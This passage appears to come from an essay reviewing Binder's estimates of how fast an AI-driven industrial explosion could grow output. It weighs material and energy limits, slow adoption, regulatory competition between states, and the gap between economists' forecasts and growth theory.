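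Oil is a more serious limit, because building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. At the costs expected for 2030, switching to solar power with batteries, or to nuclear power, would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.50 a year.

Binder's figures account well for the cost of scarce materials but less well for the time it takes to get them. In his model, a poorer mine is more expensive but takes no longer to open. For an actor in a hurry, a stockpile or an existing mine might be worth much more than a rich but undeveloped deposit.

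### Slow adoption and regulation

New technologies usually take years to spread. Binder argues that this lag would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and that a delay of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways, which needed roads and tracks.

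Cunningham tried to show with arithmetic that slow adoption wouldn't matter for long. In the example, the output that AI makes possible doubles every year, but each year the economy closes only about 3.5% of the gap between its actual output and that potential. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level and actual output is about 2.3 times its starting level, because the gap has grown so wide that even a small share of it is large.

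Under the same assumptions, real output would still be less than 1% higher after nine months. The assumptions also overstate early growth, since in Binder's model even the potential output of energy takes more than two years to double. A few years of slow adoption is several times longer than any current AI lead, though it may matter little in the long run.

Binder argues that competition between governments will keep regulation from stopping this growth. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to another, and if the United States holds back while China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industry. In his example, two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. Within two years, the first produces twice as much as the second. Cunningham agrees that the rewards for avoiding the rules would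 be enormous.

This argument is more convincing about a permanent ban than about delays. A factory and its power supply can't move to another state in a few weeks. Governments might also cooperate for a time, as the United States and China do in *AI 2040*. But an actor that controls a government, or has its full support, could remove many of the legal delays itself, and production time matters most for that sort of actor.

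### Is it possible or likely?

Most economists expect growth much slower than a yearly doubling. In a survey that Cunningham discusses, experts thought rapid AI progress by 2030 would add only 1.5% to GDP growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with slow progress. They expected this small effect even though the rapid scenario included AI that surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

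That is hard to reconcile with ordinary growth theory. In the textbook model where labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling the effective workforce multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a 59% increase, with no new machines. (Cunningham's draft gives a third, which is too low.) Investing the extra output in more machines makes growth faster still. Some of the gap may come from measuring different things. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it to GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. People might also keep paying extra for human teachers or therapists, which would hold down measured growth without slowing factory production.

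A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on an online forum complained instead that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is largely fair, because the tables can't show when AI will be able to run a steel mill, whether investors will trust it to, or whether a government will stop them. Binder partly concedes the point in Part 1, where he argues that forecasting slow growth really means forecasting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

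The series is still useful for estimating production times if the technology does arrive. Its estimates measure time only from the point when AI and robots can do all the work, and they assume a planner who makes no mistakes. Under those assumptions, and with the production methods of 2017, energy output can't double in less than about two years. An actor who hopes to outgrow its rivals within a nine-month lead would therefore need better methods as well as more robots.
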